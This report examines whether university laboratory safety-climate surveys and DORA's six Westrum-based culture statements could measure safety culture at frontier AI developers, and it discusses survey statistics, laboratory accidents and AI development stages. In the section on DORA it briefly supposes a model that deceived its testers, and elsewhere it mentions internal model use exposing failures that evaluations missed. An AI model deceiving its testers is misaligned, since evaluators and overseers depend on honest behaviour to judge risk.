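# Surveying safety culture at AI developers: what university laboratory surveys and DORA's software culture items offer

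## What a culture survey measures, and why these two are candidates

A safety culture survey is a questionnaire about how an organisation treats danger. Its staff mark how far they agree with statements such as "my co-workers always follow safety procedures", usually anonymously, and the organisers turn their answers into scores. *Safety Climate Measurement* (Keiser and Payne, 2017) lists versions for truck driving, aviation, electrical work and medicine. No standard version exists yet for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

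Anyone writing a safety culture survey for AI developers can borrow from two existing instruments. Universities adopted safety climate surveys for their research laboratories after chemistry accidents killed and maimed people. Software companies have a shorter instrument, six statements about organisational culture from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program now at Google Cloud that surveys software professionals. DORA based the statements on the sociologist Ron Westrum's typology, which sorts organisations by how they handle information.

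### Culture and climate

The National Research Council's *Safety Systems and Cultures* (2014), a chapter in a study of academic chemistry laboratories, traces the term "safety culture" to the investigation of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Safety specialists had concentrated first on equipment, then on whole systems of people and machines. Chernobyl and later accidents persuaded them that good equipment and procedures fail if the organisation around them does not support safe working.

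The council defines safety culture as an organisation's shared values, assumptions and beliefs about workplace safety. An AI developer has to look beyond the workplace, since most of the people a model could hurt work somewhere else. Here the term means the shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger. The psychologist Edgar Schein, whose account of culture the council follows, puts visible behaviour at the surface, stated beliefs and values below it, and underlying assumptions at the bottom. A questionnaire has trouble measuring the bottom layer because people can't report assumptions they have never noticed they hold.

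A questionnaire can measure safety climate, which is what members of a group perceive, at one time, about how safety is treated there. For example, a company may have a written policy that any engineer may halt a training run. Whether engineers expect thanks or trouble for doing so is part of the climate. The habits and assumptions that make their expectation right or wrong belong to the culture, and a survey gives only indirect evidence of them. Most "culture surveys" are therefore climate surveys, and a good score reflects what people believed when they answered.

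### From answers to a score

Each statement in a survey is an item, and a set of items meant to measure one thing is a scale. Answers usually run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If someone answers a nine-item scale with 4, 4, 2, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 4, their score is the average, 3.67. If agreeing with an item indicates a worse culture, as with "people here hide their mistakes", the analyst reverses the answer before averaging by subtracting it from 6. A team's score is the average of its members' scores.

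Averaging makes sense only if the items belong together. The standard check is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, meaning how far the answers to different items rise and fall together. For a scale of k items:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha is zero when the items are uncorrelated, because the variance of the total score then equals the sum of the item variances. If people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest, the total varies more than that, and alpha rises towards 1. Researchers commonly look for an alpha of at least .7.

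Keiser and Payne surveyed 746 people in the laboratories of a large American university and got an alpha of .95 from a nine-item scale. If the items vary about equally, that implies an average correlation of roughly .68 between any two of them, which is high for statements chosen to cover seven aspects of safety, from management's commitment to housekeeping. Those aspects may go together in a laboratory, or people may have answered from a single overall impression of the place. Alpha cannot distinguish between these explanations. Adding items also raises alpha, even if the average correlation stays the same. With an average correlation of .3, six items give an alpha of .72 and twenty give .90.

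A consistent scale may still measure nothing useful. Criterion validity is how strongly a score relates to an outcome it is supposed to predict, such as injuries, and researchers usually express it as a correlation, from −1 to 1. Keiser and Payne cite a meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues that found a correlation with injuries of −.16 for climate as individuals perceived it and −.29 for climate at the level of the organisation. Better climate goes with fewer injuries, but the relationship is weak. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in injuries that climate accounts for, which is under 3% for individual perceptions and about 8% at the organisational level.

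The stronger figure for organisations fits the idea that climate is something a group shares. But scoring a group is difficult in practice, because researchers need to know which respondents belong to it. Keiser and Payne could not score individual laboratories because university administrators forbade them to collect identified data.

Some correlations in this literature are much larger, and they warrant suspicion. Among people in human-subjects and computer laboratories, the same nine-item scale correlated .53 with how well respondents said they complied with safety rules, but only −.13 with the number of injuries they reported for the past year. All of these figures came from the same people in the same survey, and the compliance questions used the same five-point agreement format as the climate questions.

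Common-method bias is the false part of a correlation that arises when both measures come from the same survey. A person who likes the boss, or who tends to agree with any statement, marks 4s and 5s throughout, so climate and compliance look connected whether or not they are. Injury counts are less prone to this bias, although people still have to remember their injuries and admit to them. Part of the gap between .53 and −.13 is probably due to the low number of injuries in these laboratories, which averaged .15 per person and left the scale very little to predict. The best protection against common-method bias is to take the outcome from a source other than the survey, such as a university's injury logs or an AI developer's incident records.

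### Where an AI developer makes its safety decisions

A survey designer also needs to know which decisions the culture is supposed to influence. A frontier model passes through roughly four overlapping stages.

The first is training. The company adjusts the model on huge amounts of data and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Someone has to decide whether a run may continue and how well to isolate it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, holds that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In August, OpenAI had written that it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters, for runs that could execute code, immediately after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

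Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that, of twelve developers' published safety policies, nine set out when or how often to evaluate, typically during training and both before and after deployment. Eight included conditions for halting development. The policies leave staff to choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model, and interpret borderline results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it meets its legal obligations, describes deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold as partly "a holistic judgment". A team under pressure to find a model safe has room to do so when making that judgment.

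Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release, has become a safety matter in its own right. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks exposed kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. External safety tests can finish after a model is already in broad internal use, as OpenAI reported of its own model in its answers to a questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

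Release is the last stage, and it involves decisions about safeguards, timing and the monitoring that follows. It gets most of the public attention, and a survey writer could easily ask only about release. But a researcher who works on training runs may have no part in release decisions and still have a large part in deciding whether to report a model's odd behavior. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. Survey items need to be just as clear about which stage they cover.

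### Who wants the measurement

The most specific request comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers can demonstrate compliance by other means, and the Commission begins enforcement on 2 August 2026.

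Measure 8.3 of the safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits the companies that sign it to "promote a healthy risk culture". They must also take appropriate measures to ensure that those responsible for managing systemic risks, broadly the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The measure lists seven example indicators. The fourth is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for raising them, and understand the company's safety framework.

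This demand is fairly weak, because the indicators are examples joined by "and/or", so a company can meet the measure without surveying anyone. The wording doesn't specify who should run a survey, what the questions should be or how good a result has to be, so a three-question survey with a favourable headline result would arguably be enough. But a decent survey could also provide evidence on several of the other indicators, including whether staff can challenge decisions about risk, whether incentives discourage recklessness, and whether anyone acts on internal reports.

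Outside groups want to know the same things but have had to work without such data. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, includes "reporting culture" among its indicators. It sends companies 16 questions on whistleblowing, covering topics such as who may report a concern and which forms of retaliation the policy forbids. The companies answer the questions themselves, and none is about what staff think. Policies can mislead. Meta received reasonable scores for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but the institute judged that the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined those scores. Employees know whether to believe the policy or the company's conduct, and an anonymous survey is a fairly cheap way to ask them.

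AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, is trying to do that from outside. It and Coventry University have developed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with questions on barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to rank the companies. Its description of the survey does not mention the university laboratory surveys or DORA. There is no known published use of either instrument at a frontier AI developer, though a company could well have run one privately.

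### The case for each template

AI developers resemble university laboratories in several ways. Many of their researchers trained in one, and much of the work still happens in small groups with wide freedom to choose their experiments. The National Research Council warns that in large or loosely structured organisations, and wherever work groups have a lot of discretion, people's views of how much safety matters can diverge, and safety performance suffers. Academics also race to publish, much as AI companies race to release products. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. These similarities make a survey designed for university laboratories appealing for AI developers.

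DORA's statements are a candidate because engineers at an AI developer do software work every day. They write code, review each other's changes, ship new versions on a schedule and investigate when something breaks. The incident procedure in OpenAI's governance framework would look familiar at any large software company: staff sort reports by severity, contain the problem, find the root cause and, if needed, hold a retrospective to record what they learned. That procedure depends on someone mentioning the problem, and DORA's statements are about how people share information and bad news. This matters whether the news concerns a crashed server or a model that deceived its testers.

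Similar workplaces can have very different dangers, however. When Keiser and Payne had laboratory staff rate the risk of their own jobs on a five-point scale, people in chemical laboratories averaged 1.99 and people in human-subjects and computer laboratories averaged 1.16, close to the lowest possible answer. AI researchers would probably give similarly low ratings, and they would be right, because their work seldom injures them. A laboratory survey assumes a hazard on the bench, near the person answering. DORA studies software delivery, where the typical failure is a bad release that the team notices and reverses. An AI developer's worst failures could harm strangers, begin before any release, and be impossible to reverse. Using either template therefore requires checking, item by item, what it assumes about danger and whether that assumption still holds at an AI developer.

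## What university laboratory surveys ask and what they have found

In 2008 a laboratory fire at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) fatally burned Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant. Her death prompted much of the American effort to study safety culture in universities, according to Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* (2013). A five-year agreement put the criminal case against her supervisor on hold. *The Tool Box for Implementing a Safety Culture* (2016), a guide for university leaders, notes that her family wanted federal research funding to depend on a safe culture in the laboratory of the principal investigator, the academic who heads a research group.

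The University of California also settled with the state's workplace safety regulator and drew up policies on training and protective equipment. According to the National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), researchers reacted so badly to the first draft that the university had to rework it into something laboratories could follow.

### The Texas Tech explosion

A second accident led to a much more detailed account of a weak laboratory culture. In January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers and injured an eye when the compound he was stirring detonated. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, interviewed the people involved and published its findings in a case study, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* (2011).

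The student worked on a project on detecting explosives. Its two principal investigators had set a limit of 100 milligrams on how much of a compound anyone could make. They told some students and assumed the senior ones would tell newcomers. None of the students the board interviewed knew of a strict limit. These students thought they should keep to "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 or 300 milligrams.

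The injured student and a first-year student he was mentoring wanted a single batch big enough for all their tests, so they set out to make about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. No written rule required them to ask first. They had found small amounts didn't explode on impact when wet, and they assumed a large amount would behave the same way. The senior student wore goggles while he broke up clumps in the compound, took them off when he finished, then came back without them to stir it once more.

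The board focused on why nobody had stopped the experiment and spent little time on the goggles. Much of its explanation concerns the freedom of principal investigators. It describes academic "fiefdoms" whose heads nominally have superiors but in practice do much as they like. Some investigators at Texas Tech felt that safety inspectors who reported violations to the head of department were "building a case" against them, and some said they could not "babysit" their students.

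Oversight was also weak. Inspectors frequently found violations in the 118 chemistry laboratories and reported them, often with no result. The university's safety office had no power to close a laboratory, and its staff saw themselves as consultants. The office reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over research. Department heads had some authority, but they were also principal investigators with their own laboratories.

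The same research groups had already had two near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In one of them, a student mixed up units and made 30 grams of an explosive. A principal investigator found out at a group meeting and immediately divided the material into safer quantities. The student who later lost his fingers saw this happen. Nobody told anyone outside the groups, and some members heard about the near misses only after the 2010 explosion.

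A survey would probably have picked up some of this. Students could have reported that they had no written limit and that nobody required them to get approval for a larger batch. But people asked whether the laboratory was safe might well have said yes. Members of the laboratory told the board that wearing goggles was a personal choice that depended on how dangerous a task seemed, and the two students thought they had the danger under control.

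### From accident reports to measurement

The first major response from the profession was the American Chemical Society's *Creating Safety Cultures in Academic Institutions* (2012). It attributes weak safety cultures to causes such as uncommitted leaders, a lack of accountability and a failure to learn from past incidents. It also reproduces the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's nine traits of a good safety culture, among them a questioning attitude and an environment in which people can raise concerns without punishment. Its 17 recommendations include systems for reporting and investigating incidents and a database of the results. They don't include surveying a university's safety culture, but the causes and traits would work as survey topics.

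The National Research Council's *Safe Science* distinguishes lagging indicators, such as counts of accidents and lost working days, from leading indicators, which can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. Laboratories mostly collected lagging indicators. Serious accidents are rare in any one department, so a department can learn little about its safety from going years without one.

The council's list of leading indicators includes near misses, the results of surprise inspections, and "safety perceptions about how people throughout the organization view safety". The last item is the closest that *Safe Science* comes to asking for a culture survey, and its nine formal recommendations don't mention one. The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU), an organisation of American research universities, explicitly asked for one. APLU's *Recommendations* call on each institution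 to assess itself and compare itself with others, using measures that indicate whether its culture is getting safer.

Some universities had already begun such surveys. The University of Maryland (2021) describes publishing expectations for safe research, surveying its researchers on their practices, perceptions and attitudes, and judging the answers against those expectations. This order is sensible because setting expectations first helps a university tell a bad result from a good one. At the University of Minnesota, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from 59 laboratories formed a safety team with help from the Dow Chemical Company, and surveys of attitudes and practices were among its first activities. The National Research Council liked the programme but thought it was too early to know whether it made anyone safer.

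### The 2012 international survey

UCLA's Center for Laboratory Safety, which the university set up in 2011, commissioned the largest early survey. It was international, and Nature Publishing Group and BioRAFT, a company that sells safety compliance software, helped with it. About 2,400 scientists answered a questionnaire of almost 100 questions. Scientific American reported that 86% of them believed their laboratory was a safe place to work, yet just under half had been injured.

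This contrast became the survey's best-known finding, but it is a little less damning than it looks because the most common injuries were cuts, lacerations and needle pricks. Others included animal bites and chemical inhalation. Someone who once cut a finger on broken glass can reasonably call the laboratory safe. A more worrying figure is the 30% who had witnessed at least one major injury, meaning one that needed a medical professional. More than a quarter of junior researchers had also been injured without telling their supervisor, so a supervisor who relied on reports would have underestimated the number of injuries.

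The answers on training were even less consistent. An overwhelming majority said they had received enough safety training to minimise injury, but only 60% said they had been trained on the specific hazards or agents they worked with. Some must therefore have thought their training sufficient even though it hadn't covered those hazards. Evans, in *Just how safe is working in a laboratory?*, concluded that academics assume their laboratories are safer than they are and pay lip service to safety.

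Nobody knows how well these figures represent scientists in general. The organisers emailed people who had registered on Nature's website and wrote to research leaders, whom they encouraged to pass the survey on. People with strong views about safety may have been more likely to answer, and leaders with something to hide less likely to forward it. Some safety specialists also thought the questionnaire was too broad to support definite conclusions.

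Imke Schröder and colleagues at the UCLA centre later analysed only the American answers, which came from 991 academic, 133 government and 120 industry researchers. Their paper, *Laboratory Safety Attitudes and Practices*, reports that 18% of academic respondents used their organisation's own form to assess the risks of an experiment, compared with 51% in government and 43% in industry. The average weighted by group size is 24%, which is consistent with the one-quarter of Americans in the early results.

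The same paper found that people in all three kinds of workplace perceived similar levels of risk. APLU quotes its conclusion that safety culture is less well established in academic laboratories. That conclusion rests on whether people assessed risks and wore protective equipment. If the survey had asked only how risky the work felt, it would have shown little difference between academia and industry.

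However, differences in practice have causes besides culture. Almost two-thirds of British scientists in the survey used their organisation's risk assessment form, while more than half of the American respondents said they assessed risk "informally". Britain's safety regulator requires risk assessments, so a high score on this question may reflect the law, and completing the form may not be a sign of concern for safety. Two-fifths of respondents felt that safety training was more about complying with regulations than improving safety.

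*Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), a UCLA press release on the American analysis, reports that 72% of junior academics whose principal investigator did not actively support safety had witnessed or experienced three or more major injuries. The figure was 36% among those whose principal investigator actively checked on safety.

The direction of this result is plausible, though Schröder warned that the link was not necessarily causal. For example, people who have seen bad accidents may judge their supervisor more harshly afterwards. The percentages are harder to believe, because only 30% of respondents in the whole international survey had witnessed even one major injury, and it would be odd if 36% of the better-supervised American juniors had seen three. The percentages probably describe a smaller group, such as people who had reported some major injury,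 so they aren't reliable as rates for junior researchers in general.

### What the questionnaires ask

University surveys have no standard set of questions, but the same themes recur. The table gives one example for each of seven themes, from the 2012 survey and from a 2026 study by Raju, Utrecht and colleagues. Practice questions are about what people do or what exists in the laboratory, while perception questions are about what people think or feel about it. Words in quotation marks are the surveys' own, and the rest is paraphrase.

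| Theme | What the survey asks | Kind | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | Whether safety is "paramount, and takes precedence over all other lab priorities" | Perception | 36% of senior and 12% of junior scientists agreed | Scientific American |
| Hazard-specific training | Whether the respondent has had training on the specific hazards or agents they work with | Practice | 60% had | Scientific American |
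| Written procedures | Whether the laboratory uses standard operating procedures | Practice | 85% said yes | Raju and colleagues |
| Audits | Whether safety audits are helpful | Perception | 89% of those familiar with audits said yes | Raju and colleagues |
| Near-miss reporting | Whether the laboratory documents near misses | Practice | 68% said yes | Raju and colleagues |
| Protective equipment | Whether people wear lab coats and eye protection as the rules require | Practice | Compliance was higher in industry than in universities or government | *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* |
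| Working alone | How often people work alone in the laboratory | Practice | 40% of junior and 26% of senior scientists said every day | Scientific American |

Surveys can ask about some themes as matters of either opinion or fact. The 2012 survey asked for opinions on whether inspections improve safety, and two-thirds of respondents thought they do. It could instead have asked whether anyone had fixed the problems found in the last inspection. That question would have been far more revealing at Texas Tech, where violations often remained after inspections.

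In an article for the American Industrial Hygiene Association (Bechtold 2018), Schröder said that researchers wear gloves more regularly than other protective equipment because gloves also protect the experiment from skin oils and bacteria. A high rate of glove-wearing is therefore poor evidence that researchers care about safety. Wearing lab coats and goggles is better evidence because they do less to protect the experiment.

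A few instruments are closer to the climate scales used in other industries. The Chemistry Laboratory Safety Climate Survey (CLASS), from 2019, measures how chemistry students perceive safety. Students are easy to survey in large numbers, but in teaching laboratories they generally follow procedures that someone else has already made safe. A scale that works well there still needs testing on people who design their own experiments. The Chemical Safety Board drew the same distinction when it criticised Texas Tech for giving graduate students a safety video intended for undergraduates.

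Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, also surveyed safety climate and found three factors in the answers of 993 respondents. A factor is a group of items whose answers rise and fall together more closely than they do with answers to other items. The result suggests that people form at least three partly separate judgements about safety where they work. A single average would hide the difference if a laboratory did well on one and badly on another.

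### One university in 2026

*From Survey to Action* (Raju, Utrecht and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent detailed results, from the University of Cincinnati. A research safety council of faculty, staff, safety officials and one graduate student wrote the questionnaire. The university sent it to everyone involved in research, whatever their field, and 245 people said they currently worked in a laboratory. About 40% of these were faculty and 35% graduate students.

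The paper compares these 245 with a larger figure of 1,340, which is the number of people who received the survey according to the abstract, but the number who responded according to the methods section. If 1,340 people responded, nearly all of the university's roughly 1,500 active research workers took part, but if 1,340 is only the number invited, the response rate is unknown.

The main result resembles the one from 2012. Of the laboratory workers, 96% called their laboratory safe, although 52% worked in laboratories that the study classed as moderate or high risk. Raju and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may have normalised the risk, meaning that daily exposure has made a hazard feel ordinary.

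They are right to be tentative, because the two answers don't contradict each other. For the risk question, the research team asked people to "describe the level of risk of the work conducted in your laboratory" in their own words, then sorted the descriptions into low, moderate and high risk. An outside safety reviewer agreed with all but one of 231 classifications. A description such as "handling of carcinogens" counted as high risk, but a person who handles carcinogens properly can truthfully say that the laboratory is safe. The 52% therefore partly reflects what people work with and partly how worried they are, and the study can't separate the two.

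Answers about safety varied little with the laboratory's level of risk. Only ten people called their laboratory unsafe, three of them in low-risk laboratories, five in moderate-risk ones and two in high-risk ones. About 19 of the 21 people in high-risk laboratories therefore called them safe. All 19 may have had excellent controls, or people may answer yes to "Is your laboratory safe?" almost regardless of the circumstances.

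The questions about practice produced more useful answers, because they suggested things that the university could fix. Only 68% of respondents said that their laboratory documented near misses, the kind of event that preceded the Texas Tech explosion. A quarter had trouble finding the online training materials, though most of them thought the training was good once they found it. Among graduate students, 81% received training specific to their laboratory when they started, compared with 54% of staff. Sixty-nine percent of staff said that their laboratory used standard operating procedures, compared with 91% of graduate students.

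The paper reports that 68% "of laboratories" documented near misses, but the survey counted people. Ten members of one well-run laboratory would count ten times, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can tell how many laboratories the 245 answers came from. The sample also included only about 39 staff members, so their 69% amounts to 27 people.

The council revised the questionnaire several times but did not run a pilot test, in which a small separate group tries out the questions before the survey. The team could not classify 14 answers to the risk question, some because the respondent had misunderstood it, and a pilot would probably have caught this problem. A pilot could also have checked what people meant by a near miss. The paper quotes the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's definition, which includes unsafe conditions and unsafe behaviour. Someone who thinks only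 of fires that almost started may answer differently from someone in the same laboratory who uses that definition.

The study reports no Cronbach's alpha either. Raju and colleagues argue that internal consistency is the wrong test for a survey made up mainly of separate questions about operations. This is a fair defence, because a laboratory that documents near misses may not have training that is easy to find, and nobody averaged the answers into a score. But it means the survey has no scale that a survey of AI developers could borrow. Because each question has to be interpreted on its own, the missing pilot is a more serious weakness than the missing alpha.

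### Supervisors see a safer laboratory

University surveys with different designs and in different countries have repeatedly found that senior people think better of laboratory safety than junior people do. In the 2012 survey, 94% of senior researchers but 69% of junior ones believed that appropriate safety measures were in place, according to Lab News' *Are you safe in your lab?*. Supervisors at EPFL also rated safety higher than others did. At Cincinnati, faculty members were more likely than graduate students to call their laboratory safe.

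The Cincinnati difference was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but it is the weakest evidence of the three. Only ten people in the whole sample called their laboratory unsafe, so a few changed answers could have removed the difference. The 2012 gap of 25 percentage points is much harder to dismiss as chance.

One explanation is that supervisors are not there to see what happens. Senior researchers in the 2012 survey spent an average of 22 hours a week in the laboratory, and junior researchers spent 40. The answers on working alone fit this explanation, since people can observe whether someone is working alone, and juniors reported it far more often. At Cincinnati, faculty made up 72% of the people who spent fewer than ten hours a week in the laboratory. Yet the Cincinnati study found no relationship between the hours people spent in the laboratory and whether they called it safe. This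 is only weak evidence against the explanation, because just ten people did not call their laboratory safe, and a test with so few would miss most real effects.

Supervisors may also be reluctant to give a low rating because they are responsible for the laboratory and would be criticising themselves. Or they may know more, and recognise controls that a first-year student doesn't notice. These explanations have different implications for whose ratings are right, but the surveys can't show which is correct because they never match supervisors with their own students. The senior and junior respondents come mostly from different laboratories, so some of the gap between their ratings could reflect differences between those laboratories.

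A matched comparison would need group-level data, with enough people in each group to protect anonymity. That is difficult in a laboratory of five, where everyone can guess who gave the critical answers. Anonymity matters to students because they depend on the principal investigator for their professional advancement, and the National Research Council found that this imbalance may make them less willing to raise safety concerns.

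A survey should at least report supervisors' answers separately. Faculty were the largest group in the Cincinnati sample and had the most positive view, so any overall average there leans towards their answers.

### How much the answers can show

An important advantage of questions about practices is that someone can check the answers. If 68% of people say their laboratory documents near misses, a safety officer can ask to see the documents. The answers also suggest a remedy, and in 2012 they distinguished academic from industrial laboratories, while perceptions of risk did not.

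But a question about safety practices can be too easy to satisfy. Texas Tech had a written chemical hygiene plan before the explosion. The principal investigators knew it existed but had not read all of it, and its main safeguards addressed the health effects of chemicals, not the risk of explosion. If asked whether their laboratory had a written safety plan, they could truthfully have said yes. A better question would have asked whether the laboratory had a written limit on how much explosive a student could make. Good questions about practices are specific to the hazard, which also makes them the hardest to reuse in a different workplace, such as an AI developer.

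Perception questions vary more in quality than the surveys' headlines suggest, and general questions about danger have performed badly. Bechtold reports that in the 2012 survey, researchers' perception of risk was unrelated to their age, job experience or safety training, and that principal investigators had no effect on it. At Cincinnati, calling the laboratory safe was also unrelated to experience, hours or training. Training might make people both more alert to hazards and more confident in handling them, and these effects could cancel out. Whatever the reason, a university that improved its training could not expect the answers to these questions to reflect the improvement.

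They also leave little room for variation. If 96% of people say their laboratory is safe, and they answer independently, a group of 20 would contain fewer than one dissenter on average, and about 44% of such groups would be unanimous by chance. A score like that can't be used to rank groups, and it can hardly rise from one year to the next.

Surveys are useful for measuring how people expect others to react, because those expectations affect safety even when they are wrong. A student who expects the professor to be angry about a spill will not report it, whether or not the professor would be angry. Students and postdoctoral researchers told the National Research Council that they did not feel able to raise concerns with their adviser or labmates and expected to suffer if they pushed for changes. An inspection of the laboratory would not reveal this. The Cincinnati questionnaire concentrated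 on operations and included little on this subject.

Questions about practices can sometimes detect the same fear indirectly. The 2012 survey asked whether people had ever had an injury that they did not report to their supervisor. Because the question is about a past event, answers are less likely to reflect a vague general impression than answers to "Do you feel comfortable reporting injuries?" People still have to admit to something they once chose to hide, which is a good reason to keep their answers anonymous.

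The largest gap in the evidence is that Keiser and Payne's survey, the 2012 survey and the Cincinnati survey included no comparison of answers with independent accident records. Researchers could make this comparison without giving up anonymity. For example, the Cincinnati survey recorded each respondent's college, so its team could have compared answers from medicine or engineering with those colleges' incident logs. In another approach, described by Scientific American in 2013, a project led by the anthropologist Susan Silbey at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out to track changes in safety culture through seven years of inspection records.

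## DORA's six culture items and the evidence behind them

DORA has tested its six culture statements against outcomes far more often than universities have tested theirs. The theory behind the statements began with safety, but DORA's outcomes concern software delivery and company success, not injuries.

### Westrum's three types

Westrum first presented his typology at a World Bank conference on systems safety in 1988. The best-known version appears in his article *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004), which is written for medical readers and draws many of its examples from accidents in aviation and health care.

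Westrum argues that leaders' preoccupations shape a culture, because staff see what leaders reward and punish and adjust to it. Leaders who care most about personal power produce a pathological culture, in which people hoard information or use it against each other. Leaders who care most about rules and departmental territory produce a bureaucratic culture, in which information goes through the standard channels and may arrive too late. Leaders who care most about the mission produce a generative culture, in which people get information to whoever needs it, through a back channel if necessary.

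His example of a pathological response comes from 2003, when a Medicare official threatened to fire the programme's chief actuary if he revealed unwelcome budget estimates. He illustrates the bureaucratic type with 11 September 2001, when New York's police knew the north tower was about to collapse but did not tell the firefighters inside.

The types matter for safety because they respond differently to signs of trouble. Westrum lists a range of six responses: suppressing the signal, containing it, managing its publicity, fixing the one case, fixing every similar case, and inquiring into the cause. After an ATR-72 airliner crashed in Italy, the French aviation industry put pressure on the investigation, and the report avoided assigning blame. No worldwide alert went out about a fault that could make a wing dip suddenly. Westrum thinks this may have led to the crash of a second ATR-72 in Illinois.

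Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts did the opposite in 1999. After a urologist noticed two wrong biopsy results, the hospital audited 279 biopsies and found 20 errors. It then hired consultants to check about 6,000 more, told the state authorities, and wrote 88,000 letters to patients.

These cases explain the theory well, but Westrum chose them because they fit it, and he admits that systematic tests are rare. The best one he cites is Amy Edmondson's study of eight hospital departments. Departments whose nursing supervisors encouraged openness reported far more errors than those whose supervisors stressed hierarchy, and the highest rate was ten times the lowest. The open departments probably did not make ten times as many mistakes, so the difference mostly reflects willingness to report. The study is therefore good evidence that culture affects the flow of information, but weak evidence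 that it affects harm to patients.

Evidence on harm was mixed. A 1986 study suggested that cooperation in intensive care units lowered mortality, but a follow-up did not confirm this. Westrum says in his abstract that the connection between culture and safety needs more exploration before anyone can call it definitive.

He also notes that the typology "is not a direct measure of safety culture". Good information flow helps an organisation achieve whatever goals it has, and safety may not be among them. He also did not design the typology as a questionnaire. He wanted categories clear enough for people to place their own organisation in them, and worried that culture would otherwise become an arcane matter that only questionnaires could measure.

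### From six behaviours to six statements

DORA turned the typology into a questionnaire anyway. The table pairs each of Westrum's six behaviours, as reproduced in DORA's guide to organisational culture, with the closest questionnaire statement.

| Behaviour | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative | DORA's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Low | Modest | High | Information is actively sought |
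| Treatment of messengers | Punished | Neglected | Trained | Messengers are not punished when they deliver news of failures or other bad news |
| Responsibility | Shirked | Narrow | Shared risks | Responsibilities are shared |
| Bridging between groups | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged | Cross-functional collaboration is encouraged and rewarded |
| Response to failure | Scapegoating | Justice | Inquiry | Failures are treated primarily as opportunities to improve the system |
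| Response to novelty | Crushed | Seen as a problem | Implemented | New ideas are welcomed |

DORA's six statements don't exactly match Westrum's generative type. Seeking information isn't the same as cooperating, although it is arguably closer to Westrum's main idea. The statement on messengers is also weaker than the generative type requires, because it describes only the absence of punishment, while the other five describe something good that happens. An engineer in a bureaucratic culture, where managers neglect messengers, can truthfully give the highest answer even if nobody reads her warnings, since nobody has punished her.

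All six statements describe the generative end of Westrum's scheme, so a low score suggests that a culture is not generative but can't show whether it is bureaucratic or pathological. DORA gives no cut-off scores for the three types.

Respondents answer on a seven-point scale, from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neither agree nor disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). DORA advises presenting the statements together without a title, so that a label such as "culture" doesn't influence the answers. It recommends keeping any changes to the wording minor, to preserve the statements' statistical properties.

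DORA has used two wordings. In the guide, five of the six statements begin "On my team"; the one about messengers doesn't. In DORA's *Survey Questions* for its Core Model, a standing summary of its main findings, all six follow the words "In my organization". This difference can change a respondent's answer. Westrum describes how a generative unit inside a less generative organisation can become the target of jibes and political attacks. A member of such a unit might give a 6 for the team and a 3 for the organisation, so scores from the two wordings aren't comparable.

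DORA averages the answers to the six statements. Suppose an engineer answers 6 on seeking information, 3 on messengers, 6 on shared responsibilities, 6 on collaboration, 5 on failures and 7 on new ideas. Her average is 5.5, well on the positive side of the scale, but the 3 means that she somewhat disagrees that messengers go unpunished. A colleague who alternates between 5 and 6 has the same average but at least somewhat agrees that messengers go unpunished. That difference matters more for safety than the shared average, so the answers to individual statements need reporting too.

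### How DORA checks the items

DORA's researchers treat culture as a latent construct, which they can't observe directly and have to infer from several answers. Before relating a construct to anything else, they check its reliability, convergent validity and discriminant validity. Reliability here means internal consistency, which Cronbach's alpha measures. Convergent validity means that items meant to measure the same thing correlate with each other, and discriminant validity means that items meant to measure different things do not.

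The checks can change a survey. In *Accelerate*, their 2018 book on the research, Forsgren, Humble and Kim describe a set of items on how teams learn that something has failed. They expected the items to form one scale, but the answers fell into two groups, one about hearing from people such as customers and the other about alerts from monitoring systems. They therefore treated the two as separate constructs.

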